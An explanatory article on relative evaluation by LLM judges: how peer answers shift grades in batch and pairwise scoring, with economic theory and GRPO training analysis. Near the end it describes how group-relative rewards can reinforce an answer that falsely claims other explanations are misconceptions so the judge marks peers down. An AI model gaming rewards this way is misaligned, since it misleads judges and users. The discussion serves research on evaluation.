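# Do strong peer answers distort the grading of AI responses? Relative evaluation in pairwise and batch scoring by LLM judges

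## Grading AI answers alone, in pairs and in batches

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare answers, usually from other language models. It reads a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, then outputs a number, a pass or fail, or a preference. People use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of what they want from AI systems, such as a clear explanation or a useful business report, has no answer key that a simple program could check.

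Public leaderboards depend on these grades. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, describes how it grades the AA-Briefcase benchmark in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The benchmark consists of office projects that run over several simulated weeks, and it makes up 15% of the firm's overall index. Some checks are pass-or-fail criteria for a single submission. For others, a judge reads two models' submissions for the same task and picks the one with the deeper analysis or the more professional presentation. The firm draws each judge from a panel of three models by different companies, to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family.

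Developers run tests of this kind before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes AA-Briefcase and an automated audit of the model's behavior among the pre-deployment evaluations. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarizes how Anthropic ran that audit on an earlier model. Across 2,300 sessions, one model probed the tested model in simulated scenarios, and a separate judge model scored the tested model's behavior.

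A grade can also serve as the reward in training. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question and learns to produce more answers like those that earned higher rewards than the rest. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained two small models this way, with eight answers per question and another language model as the judge. If the judge grades a worse answer above a better one, the model learns to produce more answers like the worse one.

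### Three formats

Suppose the question is why the Moon has phases and how long a full cycle takes. The *target answer*, the one whose grade we are examining, is: "The Moon goes around the Earth, so we see more or less of its sunlit side. A full cycle takes about 27 days." The explanation is right, but the phases repeat every 29.5 days; 27 days is roughly how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth. Say a fair grade is 6 out of 10.

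In *pointwise scoring* the judge sees one answer per prompt and grades it on an absolute scale:

> Grade this answer from 1 (poor) to 10 (excellent) and write only the number. Question: Why does the Moon have phases, and how long does a full cycle take? Answer: The Moon goes around the Earth, so we see more or less of its sunlit side. A full cycle takes about 27 days.

Real prompts are often not much longer. The one in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) has a scale from 0 to 100 and four short criteria: helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) writes this kind of score as $r(x, y)$, a function of the question $x$ and the answer $y$. Other answers can't affect the score because they aren't in the formula, but the judge also has nothing to compare the answer with. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi,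 Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) points out that absolute scores can miss subtle differences and are hard to calibrate, since one judge's 6 may be another's 8.

*Pairwise comparison* drops the scale and asks for a choice:

> Which of these two answers to the question is better? Write A, B or TIE. Question: [...] Answer A: [...] Answer B: [...]

Comparing answers in pairs makes judges respond to small differences, including ones that should not count. Tripathi and colleagues asked four judges to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions. Both answers in each pair followed them equally well, but one had an irrelevant feature, such as a more assertive tone. The judges declared a tie in 2–7% of the pairs, yet when they scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85–93% of cases.

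In *batch scoring* the judge gets several answers in one prompt and grades each of them:

> Grade every answer below from 1 (poor) to 10 (excellent). Write one number per answer, in the same order. Question: [...] Answer 1: [...] Answer 2: [...] and so on, up to Answer 25: [...]

The answers need not share a question. In many batches every item brings its own.

Batching is popular mainly because it is cheap. A user pays for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads, and a careful grading prompt, with its criteria and worked examples, may be much longer than the answer it applies to. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each answer takes 100, grading one answer alone uses 1,100 input tokens. In a batch of 25, the answers share the instructions, so each uses only 140. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) give the example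 of a project that labels 100,000 texts on four variables. Labelling one text on one variable at a time takes 400,000 calls to the model. Putting 25 texts and all four variables in each prompt reduces this to 4,000 calls and cuts the token bill by more than 80%. They also tested accuracy on tweets labelled by human experts, and six of eight models lost less than two percentage points in batches of up to 100. However, sorting tweets is easier than grading essays or reports, and an average can hide considerable changes in individual verdicts.

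### One answer, two sets of peers

A target's *peer answers* are the other answers that the judge sees or that are used to calculate the target's score. The Moon answer could be graded in a batch with three weak peers, where one attributes the Moon's phases to the Earth's shadow, another to clouds, and a third to changes in the Moon's own light. The same text could then be graded in a batch with strong peers, which explain that the Sun always lights half of the Moon and why the 29.5-day cycle of phases is longer than one orbit. Should the target's grade change when only its peers have changed?

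Most people who batch answers to cut costs assume that batching does not change the grades. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) call this assumption *separability*, meaning that a grade depends only on the answer itself, not on its peers or position. Let $Y_i(c)$ be the grade of item $i$ in context $c$, where the context consists of the item's slot in the prompt, its peers and their order. A grader is separable when moving an item from one context $c$ to another context $c'$ never changes its grade, so that $Y_i(c) = Y_i(c')$ always holds.

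Pointwise scoring is separable by construction because the context contains no other answers. Batch scoring has no such guarantee. The model writes its grades in order, so by the time it grades the twelfth of 25 answers, it has read all the others and written eleven grades. Either could affect the next grade. On two tasks with many borderline cases, Xie and Alanwar found that random regrouping changed 11–22% of the decisions of five small models.

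Separability can fail through a *contrast* effect, in which strong peers lower the target's grade and weak peers raise it. The target then gets 7 among the weak Moon answers and 5 among the strong ones. *Assimilation* has the opposite effect, so the target gets 5 among the weak answers and 7 among the strong ones. Separability can also fail in no particular direction, when strong peers raise some targets' grades and lower others' by about as much, leaving the average about the same. An experiment that shuffles batches at random can therefore show that peers or positions matter without showing whether strong peers help or hurt.

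### Four ways in which strong peers can change a result

Suppose the Moon answer gets 7 among weak peers and 5 among strong ones. The difference has at least four possible explanations, and only some of them involve a grading error. Swapping weak peers for strong ones is not enough alone to distinguish between them, so each needs to be examined separately.

The judge's standard may have moved. If so, the judge found the same merits and faults in the Moon answer both times but scored them differently, because an answer that looks good beside nonsense looks thin beside a small essay. Assimilation is the same error in the opposite direction, as when a judge that has just written a row of 9s gives another high score. Both effects distort a grade that is supposed to be absolute, because they change the score without any new information about the answer.

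Alternatively, the strong peers may have given the judge useful information. A judge that grades the target alone may accept "about 27 days" because the figure is familiar and nearly right. The mistake is easy to notice next to an answer that gives 29.5 days and explains the difference. In that case, the 5 is a better grade than the 7. Some evidence supports this possibility. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) cites several studies in which language models judged more reliably when they saw several items together, though its own joint scoring also had a failure caused by the influence of earlier items in the prompt. In the tweet study by Pipal and colleagues, several models sorted tweets by topic more accurately in larger batches, possibly because the neighbouring tweets showed the boundaries between categories. Peers can also mislead the judge, for instance if three of them confidently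 repeat the story about the Earth's shadow. Whether a shift in the grade is justified depends on whether the peers gave the judge relevant information about the target that it did not already have.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether another answer changes a grade by moving the judge's standard or by giving the judge new information. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added one model answer, labelled as worth the top score of 5, to prompts that otherwise asked for the grade of a single response. This changed 35–49% of the grades, depending on the judge and the dataset. With GPT-4o as the judge, it changed about 46%, compared with 16–25% when they only reordered or relabelled the steps of the grading scale on the same data. One extra answer can therefore change many grades, even in an otherwise pointwise prompt. However, the share of changed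 grades doesn't show whether the added answer exposed real errors in the responses or made adequate responses look poor.

Some results depend on the peers by design, even when the judge's opinion of each answer stays the same. In pairwise comparison, the Moon answer has a win rate of 100% against the weak peers and zero against the strong ones, and every verdict is correct. Leaderboards reduce this problem with Elo ratings, a system from chess that takes opponents' strength into account. But an Elo rating is meaningful only in relation to other ratings. The standard formula turns the difference between two ratings into an expected win rate (400 points more means winning about 91% of the time), so someone has to fix one model's rating before the others can have a number. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, to 1000. The resulting rankings can still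 be accurate. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that model rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy where the correct answers are known. A win rate becomes misleading when someone reads it as a measure of absolute quality, or compares win rates that models earned against different opponents.

Training with GRPO has the same property by design. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* illustrates its measures with a group of eight answers, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. The mean is 0.675, so the answer with 0.6 is below average and training makes answers like it less likely. In a group where most answers got 0.3, the same 0.6 would count as a success.

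Batch grading can be relative too, depending on the prompt's wording. Xie and Alanwar's grading prompt includes the sentence "Each answer is graded on its own," but the batch prompt in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) forbids giving two answers the same score. Under such a rule, with whole numbers from 1 to 5, the lowest-ranked of four excellent answers can get at most a 2. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026) presents DataMaster, a system that selects training examples for language models. Its judge is instructed to rate the examples in a batch "comparatively" and to use the whole scale within the batch, so it is following instructions when it gives an average example a lower score because the others are strong. This becomes a problem when DataMaster pools the scores from all batches into a single ranking and keeps the top of it. Examples from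 strong batches then compete with examples from weak ones, and the scores don't show which batch an example was graded in.

The last explanation is order rather than peer quality. When the peers change, the target's position or the order of the other answers often changes too, and judges are sensitive to both. The usual precaution in a pairwise test is to run every comparison twice with the answers swapped, as Tripathi and colleagues did, but a batch of 25 has far too many possible orders for that. In an example from Xie and Alanwar, a student wrote that an organism's "optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", and a human marked the answer correct. The model Qwen3-4B graded it correct on its own, only partially correct as item 14 of one random batch and item 15 of another, and correct again as item 8 of a third, each time with high confidence. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions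 in the first batch made no difference. The example proves that the grader is not separable, but it doesn't show why the grade changed, because the three batches differed in their members, the order of those members and the position of the student's answer. Identifying the cause requires holding some of these fixed while changing the others.

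## When a grade should depend on the other answers

Suppose an experimenter swaps weak peers for strong ones, holds everything else fixed, and the target's grade falls by half a point. Whether this is an error depends on how far the grade should have fallen, which is not always zero. Economists have studied a closely related problem since the 1970s. An employer sees what each worker produced but not how hard each one worked, and must decide whether one worker's pay should depend on the others' results. Their theory gives the conditions under which it should and, with a few added assumptions, can be used to calculate how much a grade should move.

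### Judging workers by one another's results

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an employer and a single worker. The worker chooses an effort $a$ that the employer cannot see. Effort and luck together produce a result $x$, and the worker's pay can depend on $x$. The employer may also observe something else, $y$. Holmström proved that a contract using $y$ can make both sides better off if and only if $y$ is informative, meaning that it adds something about the effort that $x$ does not already contain. Formally, $y$ is uninformative when the joint probability of the two observations splits into two factors,

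$$f(x,y;a) = g(x,y)\,h(x,a),$$

so that the effort appears only in the factor without $y$. An informative signal can be very noisy and still improve the contract, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use.

One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. Some breakdowns start in a part he services and others in a part he cannot influence. If the employer can find out which part failed, the contract should pay more for the same running time when the failure was outside the repairman's control, because knowing which part failed helps to separate effort from bad luck.

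In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) distinguishes two ways an extra observation can help in judging a worker's effort. It can be evidence about the effort itself or about the outside conditions that affected the result. Colleagues' results usually help in the second way. If every salesperson in a region had a bad year, conditions there were probably bad, so one person's poor sales are weaker evidence of laziness. This is the case for relative performance evaluation, or judging someone partly by how others performed under the same conditions. It seems to break the accounting rule that people should answer only for what they control, since nobody controls a colleague's sales. Holmström replies that a worker's own sales already depend on conditions the worker can't control. Correcting for colleagues' results removes some of that dependence.

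The argument supports comparison only as a source of information. Holmström (1982) writes in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, "Competition per se is worthless." He also found that an employer often doesn't need every colleague's result. Green and Stokey (1983) report his finding in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*: the group's average output contains everything the outputs can reveal about a shock that adds to, or multiplies, everyone's output.

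Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied a cruder kind of comparison, in which pay depends only on who produced more. They split the error in a worker's measured output into an individual part and a part shared by everyone in the same activity. One of their examples of shared error is a supervisor whose bias affects all workers similarly, which is close to one LLM judge grading several answers. Comparing two workers removes the shared error but includes both workers' individual errors. If the individual error has variance 1 and the shared error has variance 3, measuring a worker alone leaves an error variance of 4, while comparing two workers leaves 2. If there is no shared error, the figures are 1 and 2, so the comparison makes the measurement worse.

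The drawback, as Green and Stokey describe it, is that competing against someone is like facing a random standard. They proved that individual contracts serve the employer better than any tournament when workers share no common shock, and that tournaments are better when the common shock varies enough. With a very large group, a tournament does as well as if the employer could observe the shock directly.

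A ranking also discards information about how well each person did, so a supervisor may have to be very unreliable before ranking works better than individual bonuses. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a review of this literature, models a lenient supervisor who sometimes records two failures as two successes. If hard-working employees succeed half the time and their results have a correlation of 0.4, the review's formula implies that a tournament beats individual bonuses only when the supervisor makes this mistake in more than 59% of double failures.

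### How far should a grade fall?

Grading a finished answer is simpler than paying a worker, because the answer's quality is already fixed and the judge only has to estimate it. Let $x$ be the judge's impression of the target answer, meaning the score it would give before making any correction:

$$x = q + c + e.$$

Here $q$ is the answer's quality, $c$ is the common component, which raises or lowers the impressions of all answers in the batch together, and $e$ is noise that affects this answer alone. Before reading anything, the judge expects a quality of $m$. The three parts vary independently with variances $V_q$, $V_c$ and $V_e$, and $c$ and $e$ are zero on average. We assume that all three are normally distributed to get exact formulas.

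The batch contains $n$ peers, and the judge's impression of each has the same three parts, with the same $c$. If the peers' impressions average $\bar{x}$, the difference $\bar{x} - m$ consists of $c$ plus whatever is left of the peers' own qualities and noise after averaging. That remainder has variance $(V_q + V_e)/n$. The best estimate of the common component from the peers is therefore

$$\hat{c} = \frac{V_c}{V_c + (V_q + V_e)/n}\,(\bar{x} - m).$$

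The fraction is close to 1 when there are many peers or when the common component varies a lot, and it is zero when there is no common component.

Next the judge subtracts $\hat{c}$ from the target's impression and moves the rest towards $m$:

$$\hat{q} = m + \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_r + V_e}\,(x - m - \hat{c}),$$

where $V_r$ is the variance of $c$ that remains after the judge has seen the peers. It equals $V_c$ times one minus the fraction in the formula for $\hat{c}$. Moving the estimate towards the prior mean, known as shrinkage, is sensible because an unusually high impression is probably due in part to favorable noise.

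This example uses a prior mean of $m = 6$, sets all three variances to 1, and has four peers and a target impression of 7. Averaging over the four peers leaves their qualities and noise with a variance of $2/4 = 0.5$, so the fraction is $1/1.5$, or two thirds, and $V_r$ is one third. The weight on the corrected impression is $1/(1 + 1/3 + 1)$, or three sevenths. If the peers average 6, there is nothing to subtract and the grade is $6 + 3/7 = 6.43$. If they average 8, $\hat{c}$ is 1.33, the corrected impression is 0.33 below the prior mean, and the grade is 5.86. A rational judge therefore gives the same answer, with the same impression, a grade 0.57 lower when the peers average 8 than when they average 6.

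Without a common component, the peers have no effect. The judge shrinks the impression halfway towards 6 and gives 6.5 in both batches.

The size of the justified fall depends on the number of peers, because a larger batch gives a better estimate of what the answers share. With the same variances and the same target:

| Number of peers | Grade if the peers average 6 | Grade if the peers average 8 | Fall |
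|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.38 | 6.13 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 6.43 | 5.86 | 0.57 |
| 24 | 6.48 | 5.59 | 0.89 |

In general, for every point that the peers' average rises, the grade should fall by

$$\frac{V_q}{V_q + V_e} \times \frac{n V_c}{V_q + V_e + (n+1)V_c}.$$

Both factors are below 1, so in this model any drop in the grade should be smaller than the rise in the peers' average. If the variances are equal, the drop should be at most half the rise.

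Only the part of a drop that exceeds this benchmark is a distortion. The Moon answer's grade dropped from 7 among three weak peers to 5 among three strong ones. Suppose the judge's impressions of the peers averaged 3 in the weak batch and 9 in the strong batch. With equal variances and three peers, the grade should fall by a quarter of a point for each point of difference between those averages, or 1.5 points in all. Contrast would account for the other half point. With no common component, contrast would account for the whole drop, unless the judge had also noticed a mistake in the answer by comparing it with its peers.

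The calculation assumes that the peers come from the same pool as the target, with the same average quality $m$. An experimenter who deliberately picks strong peers breaks this assumption. The peers make a good impression because they are good, but the judge may reasonably treat this as a sign that all its impressions are inflated, and lower the target's grade to correct for it. That grade is rational given the information available to the judge, but it is too low. The same happens outside experiments when a batch is strong by chance, although over many ordinary batches the correction makes grades more accurate on average.

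*Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Kusterer and Sliwka, 2022) tested whether people follow the shrinkage part of this benchmark. In the experiment, 780 people typed out text from hard-to-read images, and supervisors rated each person after seeing only a sample of the work. The paper's model predicts that supervisors with little information will stay close to the expected average, and that those with more will follow the observed performance more closely. Supervisors did follow it more closely when they could see a larger sample. They also made fewer mistakes in processing the information, but a fully rational rater would have made none, so the benchmark describes human raters only roughly. Because the model has a supervisor rating one worker, the experiment doesn't show whether people correct for a common component.

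### What answers in a batch can have in common

For AI answers, one possible common component is the judge's leniency. A vague grading instruction may lead the judge to score everything in a prompt a point too high. Good impressions of the peers are then partly a sign of leniency, and the target's grade should come down. But a high average can also mean that the peers really are good. The judge can distinguish the two only as well as its expectation $m$ of typical answer quality allows, and without such an expectation it has little basis for any correction.

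Easy questions are a less clear-cut case because the right treatment depends on what the grade is for. If every model can explain why the Moon has phases, a good explanation is weak evidence of the skill of the model that wrote it. Someone measuring skill should therefore treat the question's ease as part of $c$ and remove it. But ease also makes the answers better, so it belongs to $q$ when the grade is meant to show whether a user received a good answer. In that case, five excellent answers all deserve excellent grades.

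Answers to different questions do not share a question's difficulty, so an easy question elsewhere in the batch is no reason to mark the target down. A lenient judge could still affect the whole batch, but a fixed standard of correctness removes most of that possibility. If the judge is told to mark an answer correct when it gives the length of the Moon's cycle as 29.5 days, it can grade the target without knowing how the other answers did. In the terms of Holmström's theorem, the answer key makes the peers uninformative. $V_c$ is then close to zero and the benchmark predicts no shift, so a grade that still changes with the quality of the peers is distorted.

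Peers can also help the judge more directly, as Holmström's lecture describes, by providing evidence about the quality of the target itself. For example, a strong peer may expose the Moon answer's mistake about 27 days. In the model, this changes the impression $x$. If $x$ drops from 7 to 5, the grade should fall from 6.5 to 5.5 even without a common component. The formula for the common component does not limit how far the grade can fall for this reason. Such evidence can also raise the grade. If the target gives the right figure but the judge doubts it, a well-argued peer with the same figure may convince the judge that it is correct.

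A peer answer can help a judge notice an error in the target answer only if both cover the same subject. A careful answer about tax law won't help the judge notice an error about the Moon. A grade therefore has the fewest legitimate reasons to shift when the questions in a batch are unrelated and the standard is fixed.

*Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2024) suggests an objection to subtracting what peers share. In its example, a manager hires two people on fixed salaries for unrelated tasks. They are equally talented, but nobody, including them, knows how talented they are. They work hard only if good results will convince future employers of their talent. If the manager reports only the difference between their results, their shared talent cancels out, and neither has a reason to make an effort. Reporting their individual or combined results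 would motivate them better.

Yildirim leaves room for relative evaluation of people who care about their reputation. Shared noise in their results, for instance from similar working conditions, is still a reason to compare them. When the manager can keep each rating confidential, the best rating for someone whose talent is sufficiently uncertain also counts the colleague's success against that person. Comparing results filters out what they have in common, which helps when that is noise but hurts when it is the talent that the report should reveal.

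The statistical half of the objection also applies to answers, although they have no careers. Suppose one model wrote all five answers in a batch, half of the variance in quality comes from the model's general ability and half from the individual answer, and the judge's impressions have no common component. With $m = 6$, $V_q = V_e = 1$ and a target impression of 7, the best estimate of the target's quality is 6.42 if its four peers average 6, and 7.08 if they average 8. Strong peers should raise the grade here because they are evidence that a capable model wrote the target. Assimilation is therefore the more accurate response, although a user who wants a grade for the text alone may not want the author's other work to count. A judge that treated the high average as leniency and subtracted it would move the grade in the wrong direction.

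### Competing for rewards

Lazear and Rosen were interested in measurement mainly because it affects how hard people work. In their tournament, two workers choose how much to invest in their skills, and the one who produces more wins a prize $W_1$, while the loser gets $W_2$. At the equilibrium, each worker invests up to the point where

$$C'(\mu) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0).$$

The left side is the cost of a little more skill. On the right, $g(0)$ measures how likely luck is to leave the two workers level, so that a little more skill would decide the contest. The prizes affect effort only through the gap between them. With the right gap, workers who are indifferent to risk invest exactly as much as they would if the firm paid them per unit produced. Judging workers against a fixed standard can have the same effect.

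Whether competition or a threshold draws more effort depends on the group. *The implications of rating systems on workforce performance* (Green and Rahmani, 2021) models workers of differing ability who either compete for a limited number of high ratings or try to reach a threshold. Competition tends to produce better overall performance in large groups, and a threshold does better in small ones. The most able workers prefer the threshold because they can predict that they will reach it.

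Competition also gives people reasons to do things other than work harder. Lazear and Rosen assumed that workers cannot choose how risky their methods are. If they can, someone who expects to lose has a reason to gamble, because the loser's pay is the same whatever the margin. Workers may also gain from sabotage, since harming a rival's result improves their own rank. Holmström warns in his lecture that comparing people who work together damages cooperation or encourages collusion. Fleckinger and colleagues explain that workers may agree to share the winner's bonus, which weakens the incentive it was meant to create.

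None of this applies to a finished answer, because its text can't change in response to its grade. An experiment on fixed answers can therefore treat relative grading purely as an estimation problem. But when a model is in training, its future answers depend on the rewards for earlier ones, so a reward based on comparison can teach it to do whatever wins comparisons.

### Rewards relative to a group

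GRPO, the training method introduced earlier, turns the rewards in a group of $G$ answers into advantages. If answer $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

An answer with a reward of 7 gets an advantage of $2/1.41 = +1.41$ when the other answers in its group get 5, 5 and 3, because the group's mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 1.41. If the others get 9, 9 and 7, the mean is 8, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantage is $-1$, so training discourages the same answer because its peers were stronger.

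Subtracting the mean reward need not bias what the model learns, even though it looks like an extreme contrast effect. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a good answer, with reward 9, or a poor one, with reward 5. Training on the raw rewards moves the model 9 units towards the good answer when it writes that one, and 5 units away from the good answer when it writes the poor one. The average move is $(9 - 5)/2 = 2$ units towards the good answer, but individual moves vary widely. If we subtract the mean of 7 from every reward, the good answer's reward becomes $+2$, which moves the model 2 units towards it. The poor answer's reward becomes $-2$, which moves the model 2 units away from the poor answer and so towards the good one. The average is still 2 units towards the good answer, but now every move is the same.

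The general rule is that, for any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the answer $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)].$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$, and $\nabla$ is the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. The baseline cancels because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so pushing them all up equally has no effect.

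The group mean depends slightly on the answer because it includes the answer's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this only changes the scale. Subtracting the group mean gives the same result as subtracting the mean of the other answers and multiplying by $(G-1)/G$. In the group with 5, 5 and 3, the others average 4.33, the difference is 2.67, and three quarters of that is 2.

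The negative advantage among strong peers is therefore reasonable. The same model wrote all four answers to the same question, so if it usually earns 9, an answer worth 7 is worse than its usual answer and should become less common. The group mean estimates how easy the question is for this model. GRPO subtracts the full mean, without the shrinkage a rational grader would apply, because it only has to separate better-than-usual answers from worse ones, not measure how good each answer is.

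Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ changes what the model learns. Bay and Yearick work out the effect exactly for rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The size of the update is proportional to $\sigma$ with the division and to $\sigma^2$ without it. If one answer in eight is correct, the question's update is 66% as large as that of an evenly split group with the division and 44% as large without it, other things being equal. In large groups, the division makes the method maximize $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. This function rises steeply near 0 and 1, so very hard and very easy questions count for more. On a collection of 215,608 math problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises these questions' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. Dr. GRPO, a common variant, leaves the division out.

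The division can also amplify noise in an LLM judge's scores. A group with rewards of 7.2, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.8 gets exactly the same advantages as one with 7, 5, 5 and 3, even if the scores in the first group differ only because of noise.

When all answers in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them because there is no difference to compare. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens to 44% of groups of eight on the same math problems. Some methods discard these groups, but *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that doing so introduces its own bias. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, the groups of eight that contain both right and wrong answers are about 15% correct on average, so the baseline in those groups is about three times the model's actual success rate. The proof also covers the version that divides by the standard deviation, which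 rescales the bias but doesn't remove it.

### When the judge sees the whole group

The argument that a baseline is harmless holds only if the rewards of the other answers do not depend on the answer being graded. Pointwise scoring meets this condition. So does the setup that *RRC* (2026) describes as typical for preference judges, where an answer's reward is the probability that the judge prefers it to one reference answer from the current model. A strong reference lowers the rewards of the whole group, and subtracting the mean removes much of that effect.

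Other methods compare the answers in a group with each other. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline in which the judge compares every pair of answers to the same question, and each answer's win rate becomes its reward. This takes many more calls to the judge than scoring each answer separately. For a group of eight, *RankBuffer* (2026) counts eight scores with the pointwise method and 21 comparisons with three knockout tournaments, while judging every pair takes 28. Putting all eight answers in one prompt would take one call. Changing one answer can change the rewards of the others in all these comparisons, and possibly in the single prompt too.

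Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what GRPO does in this situation. Their result holds for any reward that treats the other answers in the group symmetrically, which a judge that reads the group in random order does on average. It concerns the version without division by the standard deviation. Let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward that an answer can expect for itself, and $\text{ext}(y)$ the total reward that the other $K-1$ answers in its group can expect when it is present. On average, GRPO trains the model as if the value of an answer were

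$$\text{own}(y) - \frac{1}{K-1}\,\text{ext}(y).$$

An answer therefore gains by lowering the others' rewards. Gao and colleagues call this a zero-sum tournament and compare it with models of evolution in small populations, where natural selection can favor spite.

A simple contrast effect has mild consequences. Suppose a judge reads the whole group and subtracts half of the other answers' average from each score. An answer that deserves 7 in a group with 5, 5 and 3 now gets 4.83, and the others get 2.5, 2.5 and 0.17. The differences from the mean grow from 2 to 2.33, but the order is the same, and after division by the standard deviation the best answer still has an advantage of $+1.41$. A uniform contrast effect cancels out because GRPO compares rewards only within a group. It does not cancel out in DataMaster, which pools scores from different batches. Equally simple assimilation also cancels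 out in GRPO, although it pushes the scores closer together and so makes noise relatively more important.

Win rates within a group are similarly harmless when they are the only reward. Every win for one answer is a loss for another, so the average win rate is always one half and training cannot raise it, but the model still learns to write answers that beat its usual ones. If the reward has other parts, GRPO gives the win rate slightly too much weight, by a factor of 8/7 in groups of eight.

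Grading answers together does damage when an answer affects its peers' grades by means other than being better. Suppose a judge reads a group of four answers, and one that deserves a 6 confidently and falsely claims that any other explanation is a common misconception. If the judge then takes a point off each of the other three, GRPO reinforces this answer as strongly as an honest one that earned a 7 and left the other grades unchanged. This is like sabotage in a tournament, but the model doesn't have to intend it, because training reinforces the remark whenever it happens to work. Collusion seems less likely, since the model writes each answer without seeing the others and the advantages in a group always add up to zero. An answer can also gain in the same way from a true correction that exposes errors in the others, so the judge can end up rewarding both useful and misleading remarks.

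Gao and colleagues studied rewards that depend on the group on purpose, for example to keep a model's answers varied, but did not test judges of this kind. In one experiment, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the range of opinions that people gave in international surveys, with a penalty whenever two answers in a group agreed. In groups of two, the penalty lowers both rewards equally, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. As with Yildirim's two employees, the comparison cancelled out what the evaluation was supposed to encourage. The model collapsed onto the majority opinion, and its squared error relative to the human answers rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49.

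Their alternative, Team-GRPO, rewards each answer for what it adds to the group's total reward. It reduced the error to 0.08 in the same experiment. Many rewards need no extra model calls for this, but a judge that scores the whole group has to grade the group again with each answer left out in turn. A group of eight answers then takes nine calls instead of one, while grading each answer separately would take eight.

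## Human raters who mark down people with strong peers

Human raters also tend to give lower marks to people with strong peers. Much of the evidence comes from settings where raters are supposed to apply a fixed standard, so a rational rater would have little reason to adjust for the strength of peers.

In *Peer effects in subjective performance evaluation*, Cassar and Ko (2023) analyzed 75,413 ratings that 6,908 business school students gave to 130 professors. Professors with better colleagues received lower ratings. This also held when students were assigned to professors by chance, so it can't be explained by good professors attracting strict students.

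In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Cassar gives effect sizes from an earlier version of the study, which used 64,886 ratings of 95 professors. MBA students met a new set of professors every six weeks and rated each one's effectiveness from 1 to 5. When the other professors in the same period were one point better, a professor's rating fell by 0.2. Having a star colleague, rated at least 4.9, lowered it by another 0.16. A professor whose colleagues average 4.6 and include a star would therefore score about 0.3 lower than an equally good professor whose colleagues average 3.8 and include no star.

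The effect faded slowly. In the earlier data, an excellent professor still lowered students' ratings of other professors eight months later. Cassar and Ko also found that strong peers hurt weaker professors more. Peers had a larger effect when their performance was extreme or they resembled the professor being rated, for instance by teaching Organisational Behaviour I while that professor taught Organisational Behaviour II.

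A fall of 0.2 per point does not prove an error. Under the benchmark, with four peers and equal variances, correcting for a student's general leniency would justify a fall of 0.29. New students may also learn from an excellent course what good teaching looks like. However, the effect persisted when students knew how the professors had performed before, which should have made current colleagues less important as a guide. Whatever the students' reasons, when a school compares its professors' scores, the differences partly reflect who their colleagues are. These professors taught separate courses, whereas people who work as a team can benefit from a strong colleague.

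### The candidate before you

Interviews show more exactly which peers affect a rating, because evaluators meet candidates one at a time. In *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024) studied 29,466 interviews for a German study grant and 8,423 at a consulting company. In both processes, candidates were assigned and ordered nearly at random. A grant evaluator interviewed twelve people over two days and rated each from 1 to 10, where 8 or more was a vote to admit. To measure each candidate's quality, Radbruch and Schiprowski used two assessments from other evaluators, who had otherwise seen different candidates.

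The same candidate did worse when the others in the sequence were better. The person interviewed immediately before had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate. In the grant process, a one standard deviation increase in that person's measured quality hurt the next candidate about 25% as much as an equal drop in the next candidate's own measured quality. At the company, it hurt about 45% as much. After a yes vote, the next candidate's chance of a yes fell by 6 percentage points in the grant process, where the average was 37%, and by 13 points at the company, where the average was 31%.

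Having several evaluators assess each candidate did not remove the problem. One additional yes vote for a person who came just before a candidate reduced that candidate's chance of admission or hiring by about a fifth. According to Radbruch and Schiprowski's simulations, both organizations would need about ten assessments per candidate instead of three to halve the influence of previous candidates on final decisions.

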